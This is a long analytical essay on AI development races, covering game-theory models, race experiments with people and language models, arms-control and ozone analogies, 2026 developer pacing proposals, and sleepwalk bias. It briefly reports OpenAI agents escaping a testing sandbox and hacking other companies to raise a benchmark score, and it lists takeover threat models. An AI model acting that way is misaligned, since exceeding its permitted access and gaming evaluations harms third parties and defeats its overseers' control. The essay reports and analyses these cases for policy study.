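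If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails at any lag. If it is high enough for pacing to be possible but always below the upper cutoff, pacing lasts only when the lag is short enough. In the table, pacing can survive a lag of up to 0.09 units of time at a hazard of 0.6, and a lag about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9. The unit is arbitrary, so only the comparison is informative. Once the effective hazard (the constant rate that would make racing equally valuable) reaches the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag. Joint racing also remains possible at every lag, because a firm that is level with a racing rival cannot lower the frontier by slowing down alone.

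Faster progress makes a given lag more harmful. A firm that cheats gains a lead of (1 − g) for each unit of the lag, where 1 is the top speed and g is the speed of safety. If the top speed doubles and g stays at ½, the lead triples. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example to an evaluator who works inside the company.

Armstrong and colleagues seem to contradict this, because they found that information makes a race more dangerous. With two teams, μ at 1 and e at 0.5, the risk of disaster is zero if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and 42% if all capabilities are public. But their teams choose only once, so a team can use information only to work out how much safety it must give up to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, a team can learn that a rival has broken an arrangement while there is still time to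 respond. Monitoring is therefore more useful when there is an arrangement to enforce.

### Why Tan and the economists disagree

Tan concludes that a worse disaster cannot restrain a race, while Fudenberg and Koh conclude that a high enough hazard can, because they make different assumptions. Tan's winner takes nearly everything, so the firm that comes second loses the prize for good. Fudenberg and Koh's follower still earns a profit and can catch up. Tan's game also ends with a single irreversible deployment, so a rival has no later chance to reward restraint or punish its absence. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, either firm can slow down, watch the other and speed up again.

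The models also differ on whether a player's own restraint lowers the risk. In Tan's model it doesn't, because the rival deploys anyway and is just as likely to cause a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh's leader can lower the risk through restraint, because the hazard depends on the most advanced system, which the leader controls until the rival catches up. Two firms that are level are closer to Tan's case, because if one slows down, the other sets the frontier.

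Neither set of assumptions follows from the forecast that powerful AI is coming. A forecast of a fast takeoff makes Tan's assumptions more plausible, because a short lead could then become permanent before anyone responded. If capability grows through many releases by companies that stay close together, Fudenberg and Koh's game is the better approximation, though it also simplifies by assuming only two firms that both know the hazard. Real companies may disagree about the hazard, and one that thinks it is 0.3 may keep racing against one that thinks it is 0.9.

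### People and language models in a laboratory race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han had pairs of people play a simplified AI race. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more immediately, with 2.4 rather than 1.0 against an opponent who chose Safe, and 2.0 rather than 0.6 against one who chose Unsafe. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race took nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100, and players who tied split it.

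The winner then risked losing everything. The probability was a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. A player who finished behind kept the round payments and faced no such risk, whereas disasters in the models above were shared.

In their planned comparison of the 60% and 90% groups, the researchers found no significant difference in how often people chose Unsafe. A separate measure of each person's taste for risk did not predict their choices either. In later analyses, choices did vary with the state of the race. In the fullest regression, which used 2,888 decisions by 338 people, an Unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead. The researchers had not planned these later analyses,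 so they are weaker evidence than the main comparison.

The payoffs may explain why a higher maximum risk made little difference. In a nine-round race with a 90% maximum risk, two players who always chose Safe would each get 59. Against an opponent who always chose Safe, a player who always chose Unsafe would expect about 12, but one who chose Unsafe just once would expect about 99, because even a small lead wins the whole prize and a single Unsafe choice carries only a 10% risk. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a rival and a winner-takes-all prize, but not whether a shared catastrophe would restrain them.

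*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, August 2026) compares 340 of the human records with records of seven language models playing the same game, 60 players per model. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to between 73% and 83% for three Gemini models, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54%.

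People also varied much more among themselves than most of the models did. A clustering program sorted the records into eleven patterns of play. All eleven occurred among the people, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's records fell into three mostly safe patterns. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, as one would expect of a player deterred by higher stakes. People showed no comparable change between maximum risks of 60% and 90%.

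Pham and colleagues doubt that a model's choices always reflect an understanding of the game. They tested comprehension in detail on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and an expected payoff only 17%. Stronger models may do much better.

In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Adding competitors therefore did not steadily increase risk-taking, whereas it does in most versions of Armstrong and colleagues' model. But the payments also changed with the number of players, so these races do not isolate the effect of competition.

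The instructions made a much larger difference. When the researchers described a model's role as the most risk-tolerant of six types instead of the least, its rate of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If a company let such a system decide how fast to develop AI, the company's instructions would largely determine the decision.

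## Race and cooperation in practice: states and developers

Participants in laboratory race experiments can lose only their winnings, so evidence about rivals with more at risk has to come from governments and companies. In the best-known cases, higher stakes sometimes led to a race and sometimes to an agreement.

### Nuclear weapons

In June 1946, ten months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly. Bernard Baruch, its representative on a new United Nations commission, proposed an international authority that would control the most dangerous nuclear work everywhere, inspect any country, and punish violators without a veto from the great powers. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was running. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, and controls later. On December 30 the commission approved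 the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan got no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

The usual explanation for the failure is distrust. Each side's preferred order of steps would have left the other exposed in the meantime, and Soviet leaders expected a United Nations with a Western majority to run the inspections unfairly. Baruch had also made the offer less generous than an earlier American draft that Robert Oppenheimer helped write. A better offer might have failed too, since Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb.

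The United States and the Soviet Union later agreed on limits. In August 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, they and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on how many inspections to allow. In 1972 the two superpowers froze the number of missile launchers each had, which satellites could count, and in 1987 they agreed to scrap a class of missiles and let each other's inspectors watch.

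Historians usually give two reasons why these agreements succeeded where Baruch's plan had failed. Each side could check most of what the other did from a distance, and both already had so many weapons that a few more brought little advantage. The danger had grown since 1946, but there was less to gain from getting further ahead. Even so, the first limit came 18 years after Hiroshima, and the world's stockpile kept growing until 1986.

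### Ozone and climate

The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 committed governments to halving their use of ozone-damaging CFCs. They later agreed to phase them out, and every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol. The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 limited greenhouse gas emissions for rich countries only. The United States signed it but never ratified it, Canada withdrew in 2011, and global emissions kept rising.

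The legal scholar Cass Sunstein explains the difference mainly by each treaty's costs and benefits for the United States. By the estimates he cites, the Montreal Protocol would cost Americans about $21 billion and bring them about $3.6 trillion in benefits, largely by preventing skin cancer. American cuts alone would have been worth more than $1.3 trillion to Americans. For Kyoto, the estimated cost was about $325 billion and the benefit about $12 billion. The United States therefore had reason to cut CFCs whatever other countries did, but little reason to join Kyoto even if every other member kept its promises. Montreal also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and chemical companies could develop substitutes for CFCs.

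An AI developer that believes its own next model might cause a disaster is in the position of the United States in 1987, because caution protects it even if its rivals are not cautious. A developer that thinks the danger comes mostly from other companies' models is closer to the position of the United States under Kyoto.

### What AI developers have proposed

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

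A week later, employees of the leading developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories, including Amodei. A day later there were more than 1,200, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI endorsed the aim as a company, in a statement that placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

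The mood then changed quickly. In early September, OpenAI said that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes (quoted in Curi, Mills and Fried 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). On September 12, within nine hours, the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). On November 30, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits (VandeHei and Allen 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

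These people expect powerful AI soonest, and they asked for restraint as they came to think it was close. That is some evidence against the idea that a bigger prize simply makes everyone race harder. But asking for restraint is easy, and the proposals differ greatly in what they would require anyone to do.

| Proposal (2026) | What it would bind companies to do | What companies had done by December 5 |
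|---|---|---|
| Employees' open letter, July 28 | Nothing | OpenAI endorsed the aim |
| Amodei's plan, September | Admit outside evaluators with employee-like access, and agree on common standards and limits with other companies in democracies | Anthropic had begun working with evaluators |
| Amodei's plan, November 30 | Accept, by law, outside tests, government power to block training, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model helps to build the next | Anthropic had adopted a 14-day wait |
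| OpenAI's plan, November 30 | Stay below an agreed capability limit until they can show adequate safeguards | Nobody had set a limit |
| Anthropic's reply, December 4 | Report several measures of capability and risk, and let outside auditors check them | Anthropic had published its loss figures |

Amodei's November plan is the most demanding. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter by a former Goldman Sachs analyst, describes two of its elements together as something close to a licence to train. A government agency could stop a company from training a model if it judged the model too capable for its safeguards, even without an imminent danger.

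The 60-to-90-day wait slows recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps to build a better one. Anthropic's own wait is only 14 days, which the mathematician Olle Häggström harshly criticizes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, would separate the start of full self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, compared with 12 to 18 months for six waits of 60 to 90 days. Even 84 days overstates the delay, since Anthropic's older models can continue doing research while the new one is held back.

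Amodei calls the 14-day period an experiment and a small first step, and has said that Anthropic may lengthen it. He opposes the full stop that Häggström wants, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

### What to count

Arms control depended on objects that satellites could count, and the ozone treaty depended on chemicals that a few companies produced, but AI developers haven't agreed on what to count.

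In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, which could loosen as safety methods improve. They suggest perplexity, or pretraining loss, as a common measure. They don't specify an initial limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

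Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4 with evidence against a cap on perplexity alone. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, had almost the same loss, at 0.902 to 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of about 0.876 but scored only 137. A cap at 0.89 would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also worries that such a cap would push companies towards heavier use of reinforcement learning, which may be less safe.

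A cap on perplexity would still slow progress somewhat. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that models with downloadable weights improved about half as fast at a fixed perplexity as the best such models did overall. If that held for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

Kaplan would instead combine a capability score for finished models with tests of whether a model can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Both companies agree in principle on shared measures, and each has published data that helps its competitors. Nuclear test negotiators had a similar technical argument for years about what instruments could detect, and eventually reached a partial agreement covering the tests that could be detected.

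### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, accuses the companies of regulatory capture, which means shaping the rules to suit themselves and keep out smaller rivals. He objects to a proposed safety cutoff of 10²⁵ FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that this is about 100 times below the level of the leading models, so it would burden small developers and favour rich ones. Bolt's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reports that he had argued in September that companies that want to slow down do not need Washington's permission.

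That is true of one company acting alone. But competition law restricts agreements among competitors to slow down together, and Amodei wrote in September that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. Sacks's point is still a fair one to put to Anthropic, since no law prevents it from waiting 60 days instead of 14. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes the gap to the pressure on AI companies to keep pace and satisfy investors.

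Raising the cutoff to 10²⁶ FLOPs would have exempted most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, which is a good reason to keep it lower. Faisal reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, has disclosed that most of these models took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train. But a low cutoff also covers smaller developers, so Sacks is right that they would bear some of the burden.

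Other parts of the plan are odd choices for a company that only wants protection. Amodei would let a government agency block Anthropic's own training runs, leave states free to pass stricter laws, and keep companies liable for harm even if they had followed the rules. This doesn't prove that his motives are pure, because a sincere company and a self-interested one would both prefer a law that binds their rivals. Better evidence is what Anthropic accepts while its rivals are still free to refuse, which so far is outside evaluators and a short wait.

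### The United States and China

Governments have agreed on less than the developers have proposed. In September 2026, during a Chinese state visit to the United States, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes in his November essay. A hotline is easy to agree on because neither side has to give up any capability. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963 and signed a nuclear test ban less than seven weeks later, but they had been negotiating about tests since 1958, so the hotline did little to bring the ban about.

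Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account was that AI should remain "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. In November 2024, both governments had put in writing that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Without a written text, officials have nothing definite to carry out, and neither side has anything to point to if the other breaks the promise.

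Between the two meetings, on October 16, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne reported that the draft covers running restricted models overseas but not using them through websites or apps, and that it exempts technology already public through open-source releases. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. The controls might slow the spread of dangerous tools, but they would not limit what Chinese developers build. Likewise, the American export controls that Amodei wants to keep do not limit what American developers build.

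Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* reports that Trump objects that stricter safety rules at home could give China an edge. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* partly answers this objection by arguing that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models and could also steal the models. The size of this effect depends on how much of China's progress comes from American models, which is hard to measure from outside.

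### RAND's exercise with two moonshots

RAND has tested how American decision-makers might reason under this kind of pressure. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise in which participants played senior officials. Someone playing the National Security Advisor led the discussion, and the group had to recommend a course of action to the president. Participants first learned from intelligence reports that China had decided to spend $200 billion on building AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had crossed a threshold it regarded as AGI and asked for government support.

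The participants all had the same information, but they disagreed about what being first would mean. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or hinder China's. Participants who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

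The choice in this exercise depended largely on the belief that the lead would last, a point on which formal models of races also divide. The forecast of powerful AI did not determine it alone. Participants recognized how much depended on the lead lasting, and wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether an advantage would be durable. Because China appeared only in intelligence reports, the exercise can't show whether it would have reciprocated American restraint.

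### The case that racing is in nobody's interest

*Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), examines the reasoning of people who want their country to build AGI first. This reasoning assumes that AGI can be built soon, and that whoever controls it while others do not gains a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate everyone else. It also assumes that a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that some other country is already racing or probably will.

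They illustrate this view by giving a country 4 points if it races alone, 3 if neither country races, 2 if both do, and 0 if only its rival does. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does.

In reply, they first grant all four assumptions. A country in a hurry gives up some safety for speed, and they list five ways this could end in catastrophe: AI that escapes control, a group that uses obedient AI to seize power, a preventive war by a frightened rival, a series of shocks that together break down society, and a gradual handover of decisions to machines. They argue that these dangers rest on different assumptions, so a sceptic who rejects one danger still has to deal with the others. If each had an independent 5% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 23%. For someone who dismissed two, it would still be about 14%.

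They then question whether the first country to build AGI could dominate the rest. They also argue that one country's racing makes its rival more likely to race. Finally, they argue that cooperation, perhaps with some carefully designed deterrence, would bring most of the benefits with much less risk. If they are right, racing is a mistake even for the country most likely to win.

The argument is weakest if the rival will race anyway. Suppose the extra danger takes 1.5 points from any country that races. Racing alone is then worth 2.5, less than the 3 from mutual restraint. But a country whose rival races gets 0.5 by racing too and 0 by holding back. With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice only if the rival is more than 50% likely to hold back too.

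Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible and think a country can influence what its opponent does. Their reply works against someone who is certain, but is less useful to a government that puts the chance of Chinese restraint at 40% and has no inspections that might raise it. The talks in September and November have produced a hotline and some friendly statements, which give such a government little reason to raise its estimate.

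Another argument for speed is that researchers need advanced models to learn how to make them safe. Amodei accepts this argument for 2023, when he thinks a pause would have made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much. But he thinks today's models offer plenty to study, and that an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the risk. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cited both Amodei and Altman as advocates of getting to AGI before China. Both still have that aim but now want to get there more slowly.

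### What the talk has changed

Safety practice has changed the most. Anthropic has let in outside evaluators, and says postponing its next model freed staff to find and fix over 18,000 security issues. It has also begun to publish how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

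Developers have delayed some work by weeks. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and Amodei said that no safety incident prompted it. Anthropic has also held back one frontier model from full internal use and paused the general release of new ones. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped a training sandbox. That pause, like the one in July, responded to an accident, so it is weaker evidence that the talk itself made a difference.

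Spending shows no sign of slowing. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for advanced AI, reported on November 17 that its quarterly revenue had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion. Customers placed many of those orders before September, so the figure might not yet reflect a change in their plans. But none of the companies' proposals would directly cap spending on chips, and Amodei now prefers limits on capability to limits on computing power.

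Each of these steps was a company's own decision, which it could reverse if a rival pulled ahead. Only governments can make such steps binding, and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes AI legislation in the United States as largely stalled. Democrats take control of Congress in January and have promised to act, but any bill would still need the signature of a president who has dismissed calls for regulation.

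## Sleepwalk bias: do forecasters underrate the response?

In April 2023, Bensinger wrote that neither AI researchers nor the wider world was taking the danger seriously. A forecaster who expected no change in those attitudes would not have predicted that the four biggest developers would call for a slower pace in September 2026.

Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, argues that people who predict disasters often underestimate how much others will do to avoid them, and so imagine society sleepwalking into them. His examples include Marx, who expected the ruling classes to let a revolution happen, forecasts that the world would run short of resources, and the Y2K bug. Barnett later applied the idea to AI.

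Schubert suggests two causes of sleepwalk bias. Extending a trend is easy, while working out how governments, companies and voters will react to it is hard, so forecasters tend to leave the reaction out. People also confuse predicting a disaster with warning of one.

### Predictions and warnings

Suppose someone says that criminals will use AI agents to black out a national power grid by 2030. "This will happen" is a forecast, so it has to allow for whatever grid operators do in the meantime. "This will happen unless we act" is a warning about what follows if they do nothing. "This will happen even though we act" is the most pessimistic of the three, because it means the defences will fail.

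Suppose the chance of a blackout is 60% if operators do nothing and 10% if they improve their defences, which they are 70% likely to do. The overall chance is then 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 25%. A forecaster who agrees about the technology but thinks operators are only 20% likely to act will put it at 50%. Sleepwalk bias is this kind of mistake, in which a forecaster underestimates how likely people are to respond to a threat.

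Speakers sometimes have a motive for blurring the three. People know that some action will follow a warning, so "disaster unless we act" may frighten them less than "disaster". The blog post *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that climate scientists sound more alarming in the popular media than in their papers because they worry that a forecast that allowed for new policies would weaken the pressure to adopt them.

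A forecast can become wrong because people act on it. Suppose the chance of a blackout is 80% if forecasters publish 0%, and falls by six percentage points for every ten they add to the forecast. If they publish 80%, alarmed operators cut the real chance to 32%. If they publish 10%, operators do less and the real chance is 74%. The forecast matches the real chance only if they publish 50%.

A commenter under the post points out that such a stable figure exists whenever the response varies smoothly. It may not exist if the response is all or nothing. For example, if the government acts only when the published figure reaches 50%, and acting cuts the chance from 80% to 20%, then any published figure of 50% or more is too high and any lower figure is too low.

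As a remedy, the post proposes publishing the chance of disaster both with and without a response. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project do something similar when they state that their forecast dates assume no government slowdown.

### Y2K

For decades programmers saved space by storing years as two digits, so many computers would have read 2000 as 1900. In *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem estimated that Americans spent about $100 billion on the problem, including $8.5 billion by the federal government. Estimates of worldwide spending ranged from $200 billion, the US government's Y2K chief's figure in Nextgov's *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says* (2000), to $500 billion. When the date changed, hundreds of computers went wrong, but none of the faults caused serious disruption.

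Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, recalls that after New Year 2000 passed quietly, many people decided the threat had been a myth or a scam by consultants. He had led international Y2K work at the accounting firm Deloitte and thought the threat was real. The quiet New Year doesn't settle the matter, because we would expect it whether the repairs had worked or there had been little to repair. What happened in places that made few repairs is better evidence.

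In *The Y2K scare*, the economist John Quiggin (2005), who had been a sceptic before 2000, notes that Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999 and that a British task force advised travellers to stay away from the country. Italy and unprepared small businesses elsewhere had few problems. Quiggin concludes that most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted and that most organizations should have waited and fixed faults as they appeared. Managers had little reason to recommend waiting, since they would have been blamed for any failure, while anyone who recommended full repairs could credit the repairs when little went wrong.

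But tests before 2000 had found real faults. Thomas reports that when Chrysler set an assembly plant's clocks forward in 1997, the security system shut down and nobody could get in or out. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates, and about three of those (4%) had faults. That is few, but Kraft regarded every controller as critical to food safety.

The Senate committee judged the spending necessary. It attributed the calm abroad partly to repairs that other countries made in the last two months of 1999, when those countries could copy the methods of countries that had started earlier. Forecasters, it said, had underestimated how many of these repairs there would be. This is a nearly pure case of sleepwalk bias. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* adds that suppliers issued software patches worldwide, which protected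 people who had not prepared.

According to the same Senate report, experts in late 1998 and early 1999 expected 2–3% of embedded chips, the ones inside machinery, to fail, but tests in the last months of 1999 put the rate at 0.001%. These experts had overrated the danger itself, so Y2K is only partly an example of people underrating the response.

Nobody knows how much of the Y2K spending was necessary. The research firm IDC put the overspending at $70 billion, about 22% of its estimate of the world total. Barton reports in the *New Zealand Herald* that the chairman of New Zealand's Y2K commission objected that IDC had relied on less computerized countries such as Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam. That objection is weaker against Quiggin's example of Italy. Quiggin found no serious evaluation by any government afterward, and Computerworld's *Congress* (2000) reports that a House subcommittee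 declared the federal spending justified without investigating waste.

### When people do sleepwalk

Commenters on Schubert's post replied with examples of disasters that people had failed to prevent. The crisis of 1914 lasted more than a month, which seemed long enough for diplomats to settle it, but the First World War followed. Before the 2008 financial crisis, traders took reckless risks because they assumed that the monetary authorities had recessions under control. Another commenter cited climate change, where the damage has continued despite decades of warnings.

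Schubert answered that his claim was that people on average expect more sleepwalking than there is, and that he had never said people always avert disasters. The cartoonist Scott Adams had said something closer to that, claiming that humanity finds a way to avoid any slow-moving disaster it can see coming. A war that nobody stopped does not refute Schubert's claim, but a case where people expected others to act and were disappointed would count against it. The traders of 2008 may be such a case.

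The comments did lead him to list five conditions that make sleepwalking likelier. The table sets Y2K and powerful AI against them.

| Condition | Y2K | Powerful AI |
|---|---|---|
| The disaster comes too fast for people to react | No, everyone knew the date | Yes in a takeoff of months, less so in one of years |
| It is unclear whether the disaster will happen, or decision-makers can't observe it | Partly, since experts disputed its size | Yes for loss of control, less so for cyberattacks |
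| Voters have more pressing concerns | No | Partly |
| Conflict or free-riding gets in the way | No, since owners gained by fixing their own computers | Yes |
| The problem is technically harder than people first thought | No, it was easier | Unknown |

Free-riding and conflict are the clearest match. A developer that slows down alone bears the whole burden, while all its rivals share the added safety. The United States and China also distrust each other, much as the great powers did in 1914.

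Schubert himself suggested that artificial general intelligence may be a danger that decision-makers cannot observe well. Misuse of a released model, such as Grok, is easier to observe than what happens inside a company.

Nobody can check in advance whether a problem is harder than people think, because if people knew it was, they would change their estimate. A forecaster can see only how much experts disagree, and experts disagree widely about whether anyone can control AI far more capable than people.

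Powerful AI therefore looks much less like Y2K than like the cases in which people failed to act. This matters because Schubert also guesses that forecasters don't distinguish enough between dangers where sleepwalking is likely and dangers where it isn't. Suppose people sleepwalk into 10% of dangers like Y2K and 70% of dangers like 1914, and three-quarters of all dangers are like Y2K, so the average is 25%. Forecasters who say 50% every time are too pessimistic on average, as Schubert thinks, but too optimistic about dangers like 1914.

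### Studies that scored the forecasts

The post's examples are hand-picked, and so are the counterexamples. One commenter proposed collecting a representative sample of past warnings and checking how they turned out. No study appears to have done this across different kinds of disaster, but researchers have scored forecasts of several particular dangers.

The best evidence for the bias comes from the Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in late 2013. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* (Chretien, Riley and George 2015) reviewed 66 modelling studies. Of 22 models that assumed no response beyond the measures already in place, 18 predicted too many cases. Modellers who limited the projected growth, for instance by letting transmission decline over time, had errors 90% smaller. Chretien and colleagues suggest that people who know about a severe infection in their community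 become less likely to pass it on, even without official measures.

A model that assumes no further response is a warning, and it fails as a prediction when a response comes. *Inference and Forecast of the Current West African Ebola Outbreak* gives stronger evidence that forecasters underrate the response. Its forecast for Liberia included an "improved" scenario in which transmission fell, and even that overestimated the reported cases. Unreported cases could explain some of the gap. All these forecasts also concern a single epidemic, in which people could see their neighbours fall ill and protect themselves without waiting for a treaty or a law.

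Hunger forecasts cover more countries and a longer period. The US government founded the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) in 1985, and its projections account for the likely responses of those involved (FEWS NET, *How We Make Projections*). In 25 African countries, the projections were accurate 84% of the time, but they were less accurate as hunger worsened, when forecasters tended to predict too much of it (Backer and Billing, 2021, *Validating Famine Early Warning Systems Network projections of food security in Africa*). For famine, the worst category, accuracy was only 29%, according to *Five levels of famine prevention* (Howe, Fitzpatrick and Maxwell, 2024), which suggests that the warnings may have prompted aid that prevented the famine.

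Random errors in forecasts are another possible explanation, because they usually make the most extreme forecasts turn out too extreme, whether or not anybody responds. Forecasters can also misjudge the shock. *An independent evaluation of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network* (2024) found that accuracy fell furthest in the projections from summer 2020, mostly because forecasters had overestimated how badly Covid-19 would affect hunger in the following months.

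The opposite failure occurred in Somalia. Seal and Bailey (2013) say in *The 2011 Famine in Somalia* that forecasters clearly identified the risk but nobody acted in time. Howe and colleagues cite an estimate that the famine killed more than 258,000 people. Seal and Bailey mainly blame the war, which fits the condition about conflict.

The track record of predictions of total catastrophe is nearly useless. *Apocalypse now?* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021) collected 79 forecasts of climate apocalypse made since 1970. By the end of 2020 the dates of 48 had passed, and all 48 were wrong, according to *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), a summary from their university. But Rode and Fischbeck point out that people can only observe such forecasts failing, since nobody would be left to score a correct one. Their sample also contains many forecasts by non-scientists, fewer than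 half of which mentioned any uncertainty.

Another study suggests that institutions respond too little. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases in which critics accused regulators of acting on a false alarm, and agreed with the critics in only four, including the American swine flu campaign of 1976. About a third were real risks, and for another third the evidence was still unsettled. They conclude that ignored warnings are far more common than false alarms. However, their comparison relies on case studies from a series titled *Late lessons from early warnings*, which one would expect to contain ignored warnings. They also tested whether the dangers were real, not whether forecasters had predicted the response correctly.

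### How large a correction

These records support correcting pessimistic forecasts, but the size of the correction should depend on the reasoning behind the pessimism. Someone who assumed that the neglect of 2023 would continue to 2030 made the same mistake as the Ebola modellers and should correct a good deal. The correction should be small for someone who expects a weak response because rivals will not trust each other. They have already considered the response, so an objection to their argument would have to address that distrust.

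In the invented takeoff example, powerful AI raised the chance of a weak response from 53% to 62%. If visible danger lowered that chance by ten percentage points in a slower takeoff, the overall figure would be only 56%. Someone with sleepwalk bias would leave out this improvement, and so would think powerful AI raised the chance by nine points instead of three. The correction doesn't apply to a fast takeoff, where people have no time to react.

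Nobody has measured whether ten points is the right correction. The Ebola studies might suggest a larger one, but Somalia and 1914 suggest a smaller one for a danger that divides rivals. A correction of five or ten points seems defensible for AI. One large enough to turn a pessimist into an optimist would need evidence that governments and companies can overcome the conflict between them.

Other biases may push the opposite way. *Cognitive biases contributing to AI x-risk*, a LessWrong post, lists several that could lead people to underrate the danger, including optimism bias and the illusion of control. Schubert adds that people who work on extinction risk may already have corrected for sleepwalk bias, or overcorrected. He also warns against using the argument as a reason to do less, because an optimistic forecast can also be self-defeating. In the blackout example, when the forecast was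 a reassuring 10%, the actual chance was 74%.

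## Salience: does powerful AI make its dangers visible enough to prompt action?

Correcting a pessimistic forecast for sleepwalk bias makes sense only if people notice a danger and then do something useful about it. Powerful AI could help people notice, because systems that do skilled work across the economy will sometimes fail in public. Each failure makes the dangers of AI more salient, meaning more visible and pressing to voters and decision-makers. It is less clear that this attention goes to the largest dangers or leads to binding rules.

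### An argument for hope

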